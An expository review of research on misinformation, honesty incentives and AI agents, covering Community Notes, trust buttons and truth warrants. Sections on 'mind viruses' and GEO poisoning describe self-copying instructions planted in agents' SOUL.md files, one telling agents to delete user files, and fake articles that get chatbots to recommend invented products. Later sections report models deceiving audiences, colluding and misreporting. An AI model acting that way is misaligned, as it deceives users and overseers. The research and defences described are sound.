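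The evidence on the platform as a whole is less encouraging. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a study in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and another by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both could be right, because if most misleading posts get no note or a late one, a strong effect on individual posts will barely show in the total.

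Notes don't seem to reduce later misleading posts by the users they correct, either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares about 29,000 posts that received a visible note with a similar number whose notes stayed hidden. A correction prevents some reposts of one post, but it usually appears after the post has received most of them.

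### Since AI began to write notes

X first allowed an AI system to propose Community Notes on 2 September 2025. A year later, the number of notes shown per day had risen by 86%, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes and built the most productive AI writer. In June 2026, that writer produced 41% of the notes proposed and 52% of those shown. Human volunteers still rate every note, and their ratings decide which ones appear.

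The SpaceXAI writer starts from posts that users have flagged or questioned. Versions of the company's model Grok research the post and draft notes, and filters discard drafts that raters would probably reject. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and withdraws it if the early ratings are poor. Filtering and withdrawing notes saves the volunteer raters' time, and the writer's notes used only 22% of all ratings. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the SpaceXAI writer had the first surviving note 60% of the time. But it has to wait for users to question a post, and in the largest of the feeds it draws on, the typical post was already three hours old.

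An independent test suggests that AI-written notes are good. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage shrank among raters further from the centre, faster on the right than on the left. Yet X showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Where a post had both kinds, the human note usually came first, and AI notes collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Notes that raters like can therefore go unshown because they arrive late and gather too few ratings.

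Raters are now the bottleneck for community notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) finds that from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, submitted notes grew 1.59 times while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that total ratings rose only about 3%. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of six to seven hours before someone writes a note and about as long again before the note gets a verdict. An AI that wrote every note instantly would remove only about half of the total delay.

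Laprevotte proposes a rule that would get more from the existing ratings. The rule would publish a note when the note's ratings are at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. The measures include support and opposition from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published three quarters of the notes X had shown and added 35,945 others of similar quality. When both X and the rule published a note, the rule published it a median of 0.9 hours earlier, a small gain against an average delay of 26 hours.

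AI raters would be a fast replacement for the missing humans, but Grok already writes much of what the volunteers rate, and a Grok rater might share the writer's mistakes. Approval is also a different goal from accuracy. SpaceXAI trained its writer on what people had found helpful. The mathematics model in the debate experiments was similarly trained on its judge's approval, and it learned to write convincing wrong solutions. Volunteers who open the linked sources are the main protection against convincing but wrong notes. Miller and colleagues cite a check that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it was done before AI writers joined.

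### What a missing label suggests

If a platform labels some false stories, readers may also assume that unlabelled stories have been approved. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) shows that readers can reach this conclusion through sound reasoning.

Suppose a reader thinks a headline is as likely to be true as false, and believes that fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines and label every false one they find. A true headline never gets a label, while a false one escapes with a probability of 0.6. The chance that an unlabelled headline is true is then

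0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

The reader is right to draw this conclusion if checkers examine 40% of headlines. If they examine only 5%, the figure should be 51%, and the missing label has made the reader much too confident. Labelling true headlines as well solves the problem. True and false headlines then have the same 0.6 probability of staying unlabelled, so a missing label gives no information and the estimate returns to 50%.

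Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw warnings on six of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those six. But people who saw the warnings rated the unlabelled headlines, both true and false, as somewhat more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a second study of 1,568 people, the warnings also made participants more willing to share unlabelled headlines. Marking some of the true headlines "TRUE" removed this effect and slightly reversed it. Later tests of other kinds of correction have not always found the effect.

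Community Notes can't use that remedy because X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate, though contributors may write them. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) shows how much this leaves out, using 47,899 requests from early 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Grok can be wrong, but a second AI system agreed with about four in five of its verdicts, both for posts it judged true and for those it judged false. The public saw none of the 2,981 notes that contributors had written to confirm posts in the main sample.

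About half of the requests for checks were about posts that were probably true, and a system that only flags falsehoods can't help those posts. Grok answered in about a minute, while only 3.3% of the questioned posts ever displayed a note. However, Wack and Warren cite evidence that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences, whereas a note appears under the post for everyone.

### Rewarding people for accuracy

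Corrections work on one claim at a time. A platform could instead change what people gain by sharing. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) argued in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* that likes reward people for posts that others enjoy, whether or not the posts are true. The researchers tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons in six experiments with 951 participants.

In the first experiment, 106 people reacted to 50 true and 50 false posts. They used the new "trust" and "distrust" buttons more often than "like" and "dislike", and their use of the new buttons depended more on whether a post was true. The gap between true and false posts averaged 12.7 percentage points for trust and distrust and 4.7 points for likes and dislikes.

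In the second experiment, 288 other people chose which of the same posts to share and then saw how others had reacted. With trust or distrust counts, they shared true posts 18 percentage points more often than false ones. With likes or dislikes, the gap was 8.5 points, about the same as with no feedback. The total amount of sharing did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers reused reactions from the first experiment, although participants thought they were seeing live ones. A reviewer of *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* also questioned how far the results would apply to ordinary use, since people may press a trust button more when they believe they are in a study about trustworthiness.

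Later tests support this. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) review their own simulations of Facebook, in which people who received "trusts" shared accurate posts more often, even dull ones, and interesting falsehoods less often. The effect grew with practice. In another of their studies, people who had learned to expect rewards for sharing misinformation kept sharing more of it after the rewards stopped. This persistence may explain why reminders to think about accuracy work less well. According to Ceylan and Wood, such reminders change what people say they would share but not what they actually share.

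A trust button rewards claims the audience believes, so it helps only to the extent that the audience can tell true claims from false ones. If Moltbook had used votes for trustworthiness instead of karma, most of the agents that accepted the invented wristband would presumably have voted for it, and its promoter would have been rewarded.

### Rewriting messages between agents

In a team of agents, the operator can change a message before its recipients read it. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a two-stage method that needs no extra training. ARGUS first identifies the channels most likely to spread misinformation through the team. A corrective agent then examines the messages on those channels and rewrites the parts it judges false, taking into account what the misinformation is meant to achieve.

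*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification* tests ARGUS on MisinfoTask, a new set of complex, realistic tasks for teams of agents, with misinformation planted in the first round. A score called misinformation toxicity measures how strongly the misinformation influenced the agents' beliefs. In the paper's 2025 version, three ways of planting falsehoods raised the score from 1.28 to about 4.71. ARGUS reduced toxicity by 28% on average and raised the task completion rate under attack by about 10%. If that reduction applied to 4.71, it would leave about 3.4, so most of the increase would remain.

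Agents may still copy something labelled as wrong, as they did with rejected cheats. Rewriting prevents this by removing the false detail. But the receiving agent can't see that anyone changed the message, so if the corrective agent mistakes a surprising truth for a falsehood and removes it, nobody downstream can object. A true report about a product released last week would be especially at risk, because the corrective agent may have nothing to check it against.

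### A warning that names what to look for

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that needs far fewer resources, but against only one kind of message: those carrying a "mind virus", an idea or goal that spreads by getting each agent that adopts it to pass it on. In one experiment, the researchers made one agent in a six-member coding team devoted to whales and allowed it only to send messages. Teammates running on Claude Haiku 4.5 left their work to plan a whale-translation project. A belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

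A second experiment tested longer chains. An agent carrying the virus exchanged messages with a fresh agent, and the system then erased the conversation. Only files survived, including one called SOUL.md that each agent reads as part of its instructions whenever it starts. The researchers had a language model write many variants of each virus and kept the ones that spread best. The successful variants contained instructions to copy the text into SOUL.md and send it on word for word. Some also contained instructions for harmful actions. One had agents delete a user's files, with the false explanation that a previous user had left them behind.

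Agents with the virus in SOUL.md infected 55% of the agents they met. Agents that stored it in another file infected 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. At the 55% rate, an agent that meets two others infects 1.1 of them on average, so the virus has a reproduction number just above 1.

The researchers then added a paragraph to the fresh agents' SOUL.md warning of "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", and infections fell to almost nothing. They also bred new variants of the virus to get past the warning. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), they tried more than 150 over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one round. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the virus from its own file.

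Yu and colleagues' general reminder to judge independently was far less effective against claims about invented things. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast is most likely because agents had to notice different things to follow each warning. A mind virus contains a request to pass it on, which an agent can recognize without knowing whether the rest of the message is true. A variant without the request would escape the warning but lose its means of spreading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread these viruses even without the warning, and in one case cited the self-copying as a reason.

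An ordinary false claim contains no such request and can look just like a true one. A reminder to assess the evidence gives an agent nothing specific to look for.

The warning might also make agents refuse to pass on a genuine security alert that asks every agent to tell the others. The experiment did not measure this. Papadopoulos and colleagues' warned agents did spread their own correction, which suggests that they could at least sometimes tell a genuine alert from the kind of message they were warned about.

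The same approach might work for false claims that leave a recognizable trace, such as the matching opening sentences of the Bindweed articles. A warning could tell agents to treat near-identical articles as one source and to look for a page that the promoter could not have written. Yu and colleagues did not test such a warning, and a careful fabricator could vary the articles' wording, but the warning would at least give agents something specific to check.

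## When does a lie pay, and what turns it into a loss?

Corrections and warnings shrink the audience for a lie but don't otherwise penalize the liar. If lying to the smaller audience still earns more than honesty, a source that follows its incentives will keep lying.

### Training models to win approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Each time, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people, chose between them. They then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

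The trained models then competed against their untrained originals for the same kind of audience's approval, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading content. The table gives the results for the second form of training.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Deceptive messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
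| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The best-known result is that a 7.5% rise in engagement for Qwen's social media posts came with 188.6% more disinformation. The rise means that the posts won 57.5% of their contests, 7.5 percentage points more than half. The paper's summary also pairs 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the two figures in each of these pairs come from different training runs.

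The models deceived more often even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. A trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. Another output gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

Deception probably explains only a small part of these gains. Qwen's deceptive posts rose by about 3 percentage points. Even if every additional deceptive post had turned a defeat into a win, that would explain only 3 of the 7.5 points. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation explains at most 0.3 of the 5.9 points. The rest must have come from better writing or from deception that GPT-4o missed. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often.

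Lies therefore appeared even though success didn't require them. The audience saw only the messages, never the product description or news article, so nobody could catch an invented detail. The training rewarded whatever the audience liked and did nothing to remove the lies.

### The price of an invented product

The invented wristband shows how little effort it takes to plant a lie. An industry insider made up the product, the Apollo 9, in a single afternoon as a demonstration for reporters from China's state broadcaster CCTV, according to China Media Project (2026). Its supposed features included "quantum-entanglement sensors". He used software to write more than ten fake articles, and within days two AI models ranked the wristband highly (Caixin Global, 2026). CCTV broadcast the story on 15 March 2026. Some users still got recommendations for the wristband a day later, though most chatbots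 soon corrected their answers, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026).

Nobody could buy an Apollo 9, so the demonstration doesn't show what such a lie would earn. But companies pay for this kind of promotion. The Star describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package and then appeared at the top when people asked AI assistants to recommend boilers. The service had AI write articles and posted them through thousands of accounts. This trade, called generative engine optimization (GEO), was worth almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in China in 2025, 67% more than the year before. Much of GEO is legal, since a company may use it to promote true information.

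The fines so far have been small. 杨 (2026), in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*, reports that Beijing regulators fined a GEO company 50,000 yuan (about $7,300). The company had claimed a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate, and placed these figures on several platforms to improve its ranking in AI search. Investigators found it had served 27 clients. In October 2026, regulators in Shenzhen fined another small firm the same amount for mass-producing fake rankings, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026).

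### The break-even condition

Suppose that honesty earns a seller H. A lie earns G more, but someone exposes it with probability p, and exposure then costs the liar L. On average, the lie earns H + G − pL. This is less than H when

pL > G

If a lie brings in an extra 10 (G) and has a 0.05 probability of being exposed (p), the loss from exposure (L) must exceed 200 for the lie to be a loss on average. L covers everything the liar loses through exposure, including fines, refunds and lost customers. If exposure forces the liar to hand back the extra 10, the other losses need to exceed only 190.

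By this rule, a fine of 50,000 yuan with a 5% chance of exposure deters only lies that earn less than 2,500 yuan, unless the liar also loses customers when exposed. To deter a lie that earns 50,000 yuan, the total loss from exposure would have to exceed 1 million yuan.

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in this way in 1968. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies his reasoning to language models.

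A designer can change four things: the gain from lying, the chance of exposure, the penalty, and the cost of producing and proving a true claim. The last matters because G is the income from lying minus the income from honesty, after costs. Suppose a lie brings in 30 and costs almost nothing to tell, while an honest claim brings in 25 but costs the seller 5 to establish and prove. Honesty then earns 20, and G is 10. The next table shows how far each change lowers the penalty needed.

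| Change | Gain from lying (G) | Chance of exposure (p) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% | 200 |
| The lie brings in a fifth less | 4 | 5% | 80 |
| Exposure becomes twice as likely | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Proving a true claim costs 1 instead of 5 | 6 | 5% | 120 |

If the lie brings in a third less, for instance because fewer buyers believe it, it earns no more than honesty, and the designer needs no penalty. Making claims easier to prove also helps, such as by letting a buyer's agent look up a product in the manufacturer's own catalogue.

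The rules of evidence affect how likely a liar is to be exposed. The legal scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that regulators can punish a company for a made-up ranking without proving that an AI system repeated it or that it fooled anyone. Chatbots give different answers to the same question, so requiring such proof would let many liars escape. 陈 and 朱 also want companies and platforms to keep records of who produced the material and where it appeared.

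A financial penalty can't take more than an agent has. If an agent has only 50 at stake, the chance of exposure must be at least 20% to deter a lie that earns 10. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests penalties that don't involve money, such as lowering an agent's reward in training, taking away its tools or shared memory, or excluding it from the network, with harsher measures for repeated offences.

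A harsher penalty can also weaken the checking it relies on. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, an auditor decides how often to check. It earns a reward for each lie it catches, pays for every audit, and bears an extra cost when the claim it checked was true. If nearly everyone is honest, auditing loses money and the auditor stops, which makes lying profitable again. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when

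share of honest claims = (reward − audit cost) / (reward + extra cost)

share of claims audited = G / L

Suppose the reward is 10 and both costs are 2. Then 67% of claims are honest. With G at 10 and L at 200, the auditor checks 5% of claims. Doubling L to 400 halves the audits to 2.5%, but the share of honest claims stays at 67% because it depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. An operator can make the larger penalty deter more lies by committing to check 5% of claims whatever the checks turn up.

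### Why each claim needs its own penalty

When people had to write every false article themselves, the labour discouraged many small lies. If a convincing article costs 100 to produce, a lie that earns 10 isn't worth telling even if nobody exposes it. Language models have nearly removed that cost, so the penalty for being exposed now has to deter more of these lies.

A penalty that a liar can suffer only once won't deter lying when making many claims takes so little effort. Suppose the penalty is a ban that costs the liar 300, each lie earns 10, and each has a 5% chance of exposure. A single lie loses money on average, because the expected penalty is 15. But twenty lies earn 200, and the chance that at least one is exposed is 64%, so the expected penalty is 192. Fifty lies earn 500, while the liar still can't lose more than 300. If the liar instead loses 300 for each exposed lie, every lie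 loses 5 on average, no matter how many the liar tells.

Mass-producing claims also makes each lie less likely to be exposed. If agents publish 1,000 claims a day and checkers can examine 50, they check 5%. If agents publish 10,000, that share falls to 0.5%, and the penalty needed to deter a lie worth 10 rises from 200 to 2,000. Checking therefore has to grow along with publishing, or the necessary penalties soon become larger than most agents could pay.

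What counts as one claim also matters. The Apollo 9 had more than ten articles. If the rules punished its promoter once for the product, every article after the first would carry no further penalty, even though repetition helps persuade agents that count articles as independent sources. A penalty for each article would remove that advantage.

### When words alone are credible

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that listeners can still learn something from cheap talk if the speaker's interests are close enough to their own.

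Suppose an agent inspects a boiler and reports how urgently it needs repair, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The owner wants to respond to the true urgency. The agent sells repairs and wants the owner to respond as if the urgency were 0.1 higher. The owner can't trust an exact figure, because the agent would always inflate it. But the agent can credibly report "minor" if the urgency is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above.

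The owner responds to "minor" as if the urgency were 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and to "serious" as if it were 0.65. When the urgency is 0.3, the agent would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below an urgency of 0.3 it prefers the owner's response to "minor", and above 0.3 the response to "serious", so it has no reason to send the wrong message. If the agent wanted the owner to overestimate the urgency by 0.25 or more, no such dividing point would exist and the owner would learn nothing.

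Most sellers want buyers to think as highly of the product as possible, whatever its quality. Buyers who understand this ignore unsupported praise, so even honest sellers can't describe their goods credibly. The lie about the invented wristband worked because the agents that accepted it weren't so sceptical. As listeners become more sceptical, liars gain less, but honest sellers need another way to be believed.

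### Signals only honest speakers can afford

A costly signal is one such way. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can't see how able job applicants are, but education costs able people less effort. It can therefore identify them even if it teaches them nothing useful. In general, only truthful speakers send a signal if

cost to a truthful speaker < gain from being believed < cost to a liar

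Suppose someone selling a used bicycle offers to refund 200 if it breaks within a year. Good bicycles break 5% of the time and bad ones 60%, so the offer costs an honest seller 10 on average and a liar 120. If buyers pay 50 more for a bicycle with this guarantee, only sellers of good bicycles will offer it. A fee for posting an advertisement doesn't have this effect, because it costs both sellers the same. Both would pay a fee of 30 to earn the extra 50, and neither would pay a fee of 60.

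The penalty for a false claim can work as a signal of this kind, but only if the adjudicator (whoever decides whether a claim was false) rules against false claims more often than true ones. Suppose a claim earns 10 if buyers believe it, and the adjudicator rules against 5% of false claims and 1% of true ones. The penalty must exceed 200 to deter liars and stay below 1,000 so that honest sellers still speak. If the adjudicator ruled against true and false claims equally often, no penalty could deter liars without also deterring honest sellers.

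Language models have weakened some older signals. A long, detailed product review used to suggest that the reviewer had tried the product, because a convincing fake took time to write. Now a language model can write a real or fake review in seconds. Signals such as the refund still work because their cost depends on whether the claim is true.

### Penalties that grow with the exaggeration

Many false claims are exaggerations rather than inventions. Navin Kartik's 2009 model of lying costs covers these by making the speaker's cost rise as a statement moves further from the truth.

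In a simple version, the speaker gains 1 for every unit by which the listener's estimate rises, and loses (c/2) × overstatement². The penalty for each further unit of exaggeration is about c times the current overstatement, so the speaker stops at 1/c, where the penalty equals the gain. With c = 0.1, a seller describes a bicycle worth 200 as worth 210. Buyers who know this subtract 10 and aren't deceived. But they also subtract 10 when an honest seller states 200, so that seller gets only 190. In a network where agents face different penalties for lying, buyers can't know how much to subtract from each claim.

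Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) also point out in *Truth and Deception* that a literally accurate description can leave a buyer with the wrong impression, because words and categories describe things imperfectly. They therefore distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for deception. The first depends on how far the words depart from their agreed meaning, and the second on how far the listener's belief departs from what the speaker knows.

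Suppose that quirks of the available language make descriptions vary as much as true quality does. With c = 1 and no penalty for deception, their equations imply that buyers can infer only half of the variation in quality, while sellers overstate quality by 0.5 on average. Adding a penalty for deception ten times as strong as the one for lying lets buyers infer 99% of the variation, although the average overstatement rises to 0.91. Buyers learn more because sellers now choose words that correct for the quirks, and the remaining exaggeration is predictable enough to subtract.

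Strict penalties for literal untruth can therefore make communication worse. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the most efficient policies either combine high penalties for deception with some tolerance for lying, or target statements that are both untrue and misleading. Penalties for deception would also cover what 陈 and 朱 describe as a form of poisoning, in which promoters mislead AI systems by repeating selected facts, none of them clearly false. Deception is harder to measure than literal untruth because someone has to find out what the listeners concluded, though the operator of a network of agents could ask them.

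### Losing future business

An exposed liar can also lose customers. Suppose each honest deal earns h, and after every deal there is a probability d that another will follow. The seller can then expect d/(1 − d) future deals. If customers leave for good after an exposed lie, lying loses money when

p × h × d/(1 − d) > G

With G = 10, h = 5 and certain exposure, a lie is a loss only if the seller expects more than two future deals, which requires d above 67%. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, the seller must expect more than 40 future deals, which requires d above 97.6%. The threat of losing a customer therefore deters a regular supplier but not someone selling one bicycle. It also stops deterring an agent whose operator is about to shut it down.

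A lie loses the liar future business only if customers recognize the liar and refuse to return. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger when the refusal is permanent. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4 followed it, cooperating until its opponent's first betrayal and never again. With a public reputation, the liar can also lose customers it has never met. A bond puts money at risk even if there will be no further deals.

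### Do AI agents respond to costs?

All of these conditions assume that liars respond to gains and losses, but language models also lie when they have little to gain. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a strategy game announced with what they did next, and reported that 44% of announcements were dishonest when the rules did not permit lying and 65% when they did. Many of the dishonest announcements were threats that the agents didn't carry out, so some may have been changes of plan rather than lies.

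Agents may also ignore the chance of getting caught. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the 11 models that lied most readily did so in about 38% of the relevant rounds regardless of how much the customer trusted them at first, even though more trusting customers detected fewer of the lies.

Other experiments show models lying more when they could gain from it. Taylor and Bergen had 18 models choose an action in a two-player game and then send the other player a message about it. Eleven models misreported their action more often when the players were competing than when no points were at stake. Eleven also misreported more often when the message could still influence the other player than when that player had already moved. A reminder that lying is wrong reduced misreporting in eight models. Most of the 18 are now old, but the models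 that scored better on reasoning tests adjusted their lying more to the situation, so newer models may adjust theirs even more.

Models can behave this way without deliberating. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that most models broke public promises for gain without saying so in their written reasoning.

Whether a penalty deters a model may depend on how the model learns about it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles, either stating the odds or listing past outcomes. The leading reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff in both cases. Conversational models followed that rule less closely, and much less closely when they had to infer the odds from past outcomes. All the models only read about past outcomes, so the experiment didn't test what they learn from their own losses.

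A small chance of exposure may deter models less than an expected-value calculation would predict. In a betting task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were. If a model treats a 5% risk as 2%, the penalty must exceed 500, rather than 200, to deter a lie worth 10. Frequent checks with moderate penalties should therefore work better than rare checks with severe ones, even when the expected penalty is the same.

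Enforcement seems to matter more than a written rule. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied collusion, in which two agents running competing firms divide a market. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement. When a program watched the market, issued warnings and imposed fines or suspensions, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The agents also received a notice of their status in every round, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalties themselves or reading about them changed the agents' behavior.

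Repeated feedback may help models notice an incentive, but it can also lead them to misreport. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models report which factors had influenced a decision. Under one way of allocating audits, they more often reported that an influential factor had no effect. In the two strongest models, this pattern became clearer over longer interactions, when cumulative feedback made the incentive easier to track.

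Training can make a model respond to incentives that it never explicitly weighs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, training reinforced whatever the audience preferred, so models could learn to invent details without calculating that doing so would help. Agarwal and colleagues instead used training to discourage wrong answers. They trained one model to solve programming problems or decline to answer, and another to find faults in its code. With fixed rewards and penalties, the share of wrong solutions fell only from 62% to about 60%. When a program kept adjusting the rewards and penalties, it fell to 29%. On a separate set of problems, the model trained with adjusted incentives gave wrong solutions 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a model trained with fixed ones, but it also solved fewer problems because it declined to answer more often.

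Even if penalties don't change a model's behavior, the company that deploys it can weigh a likely fine against the extra sales from a lie. But if the penalty falls only on the agent's account, and the company can replace that account for almost nothing, the company has little reason to change the agent's instructions.

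## Does staking money on claims make speakers honest?

If an agent has to deposit money before it speaks, its company can't escape a penalty by abandoning the agent's account. The economist Marshall Van Alstyne uses this idea in his proposal for "truth warrants." A speaker attaches a bond to a particular claim and loses the money if an adjudicator finds the claim false. Each claim has its own bond, so a speaker can lose one for every false claim it makes.

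### How a truth warrant works

Van Alstyne first described the scheme for political advertisements, in *Proposal* (2020). A longer draft, *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem* (2022), extends it to other strong claims, such as a company's statement about where it makes a product. The scheme works in four steps.

1. The speaker makes a claim and pays the bond to the platform, which holds it. The audience can see that the claim has a warrant.
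2. For a fixed period (30 days in the 2020 version), anyone may challenge the claim by paying a fee that covers the cost of judging it.
3. An adjudicator decides whether the claim was false. This could be a fact-checking organization or a jury drawn at random from ordinary users, but never the platform or the government.
4. If the claim was false, the challenger receives the bond. If it was true, the speaker gets the bond back and the challenger loses the fee. A half-truth costs the speaker half the bond.

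If nobody challenges the claim in time, the bond goes back to the speaker.

A warrant costs an honest speaker a little, although Van Alstyne argues that it costs nothing. Suppose the bond is 200 and the adjudicator wrongly rules against 1% of true claims. A challenge then costs an honest speaker 2 on average. Tying up 200 for 30 days costs another 1.64 if the speaker could have earned 10% a year on it. These sums are small for one advertisement, but an agent that warrants 10,000 claims a month would have 2 million tied up at any time.

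The fee has to discourage frivolous challenges without discouraging good ones. With a bond of 200 and a fee of 10, a challenge pays if it has more than a 5% chance of success, which gives people a reason to look for false claims. But if the adjudicator rules against more than 5% of true claims, it also pays to challenge every true claim.

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert propose a very similar system in *Truth Bounties* (2024). Private arbitrators settle the disputes, and readers can see at once whether a claim has money behind it, whether anyone has challenged it and who won. Arbel and Gilbert suggest a fee of a few percent of the bond, which would work only if the arbitrators' error rate on true claims is below that percentage. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, the two have set up a nonprofit called Pledged to put the idea into practice. *A New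 Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, 2025) explores another variant, which adds social rewards to the financial ones.

Warrants can be voluntary. Van Alstyne expects that once they are common, a speaker that refuses to offer one will look like a liar. How suspicious a missing warrant should look depends on how many honest speakers use them. Suppose half of all claims are true and no false claim has a warrant. A claim without a warrant is then true 47% of the time if 10% of true claims have warrants, but only 9% of the time if 90% do. The first honest speakers to adopt warrants therefore do little to expose liars.

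A warrant also shows only that the speaker is confident. Suppose a speaker gains 10 from offering a warrant, the bond is 200, and half of all false warranted claims lose their bonds. Offering the warrant then pays on average if the speaker is at least 90% sure of being right. An agent can be that sure of a hallucination, and it could lose the bond without having lied.

### People sharing headlines

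Aaron Nichols and colleagues, including Van Alstyne, tested the idea on 1,490 social media users. Each user decided whether to share each of 20 headlines, which were true or false and interesting or boring. Sharing an interesting headline earned five cents and sharing a boring one cost five cents, to imitate how social media reward attention. One group could only choose whether to share. The other two groups could also certify a headline as true when they shared it. In one of these groups, certifying had no consequences. In the other, it earned ten cents if the headline was true and cost ten cents if it was false.

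People who could certify headlines with money at stake shared 24.27 percentage points more of the true headlines and 8.23 points fewer of the false ones than people who couldn't certify. The drop was 12.26 points for interesting false headlines. Free certification raised the sharing of true headlines by 10.46 points but had no effect on the sharing of false ones.

The gain for true headlines may overstate what a real warrant would achieve, because a real warrant returns the bond without adding a reward. The drop in false headlines is more informative. People could still share an interesting falsehood without certifying it and keep the five cents, yet they did so less often. *Truth Warrants* (Nichols, 2025), a dissertation covering three experiments, describes this as a spillover: people became less inclined to share false news even when sharing paid and they weren't accountable for its accuracy.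 They also gave true headlines more attention. Deciding where to risk money probably made people think about accuracy more generally. An AI agent might not carry that habit over to claims it makes without a bond.

In a second experiment, Nichols and colleagues asked 2,003 people to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some headlines had labels indicating that an earlier participant had shared them, with or without certifying them. People rated both true and false headlines as more accurate when they were certified. When certification had put money at stake, the estimated increase was 0.36 for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, a difference well within the margin of error. When certification was free, the estimated increase was 0.15 for true headlines and 0.30 for false ones.

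Trusting certified claims more is reasonable if speakers mostly certify true ones. If true and false headlines are equally common, and speakers certify 40% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, then 80% of certified headlines are true. But the false 20% gain the same trust, so a liar willing to risk the bond can make a false claim more believable, at least until someone wins a challenge against it.

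### Selling to people

Buyers in a market have a better chance of catching a lie, because they eventually use the product. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports an experiment with 250 people as buyers. In each of seven rounds, a buyer saw seven products, all advertised as high quality, and could buy up to three. Half of the buyers could judge the advertisements only by the sellers' ratings. For the other half, sellers could also attach a warrant.

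A product with a warrant sold 0.31 more units per round than one without, and each additional point of net rating added 0.16 units. The paper concludes that warrants are nearly twice as effective as ratings, but the comparison is loose because a seller either has a warrant or doesn't, while ratings can go up by many points. Products without a warrant also sold 0.19 fewer units than products in the market where nobody could offer one, so a seller with a neutral rating and a warrant sold only about 0.12 units more than in that market. Much of the effect came from buyers avoiding products without a warrant, as they should if warrants signal honesty.

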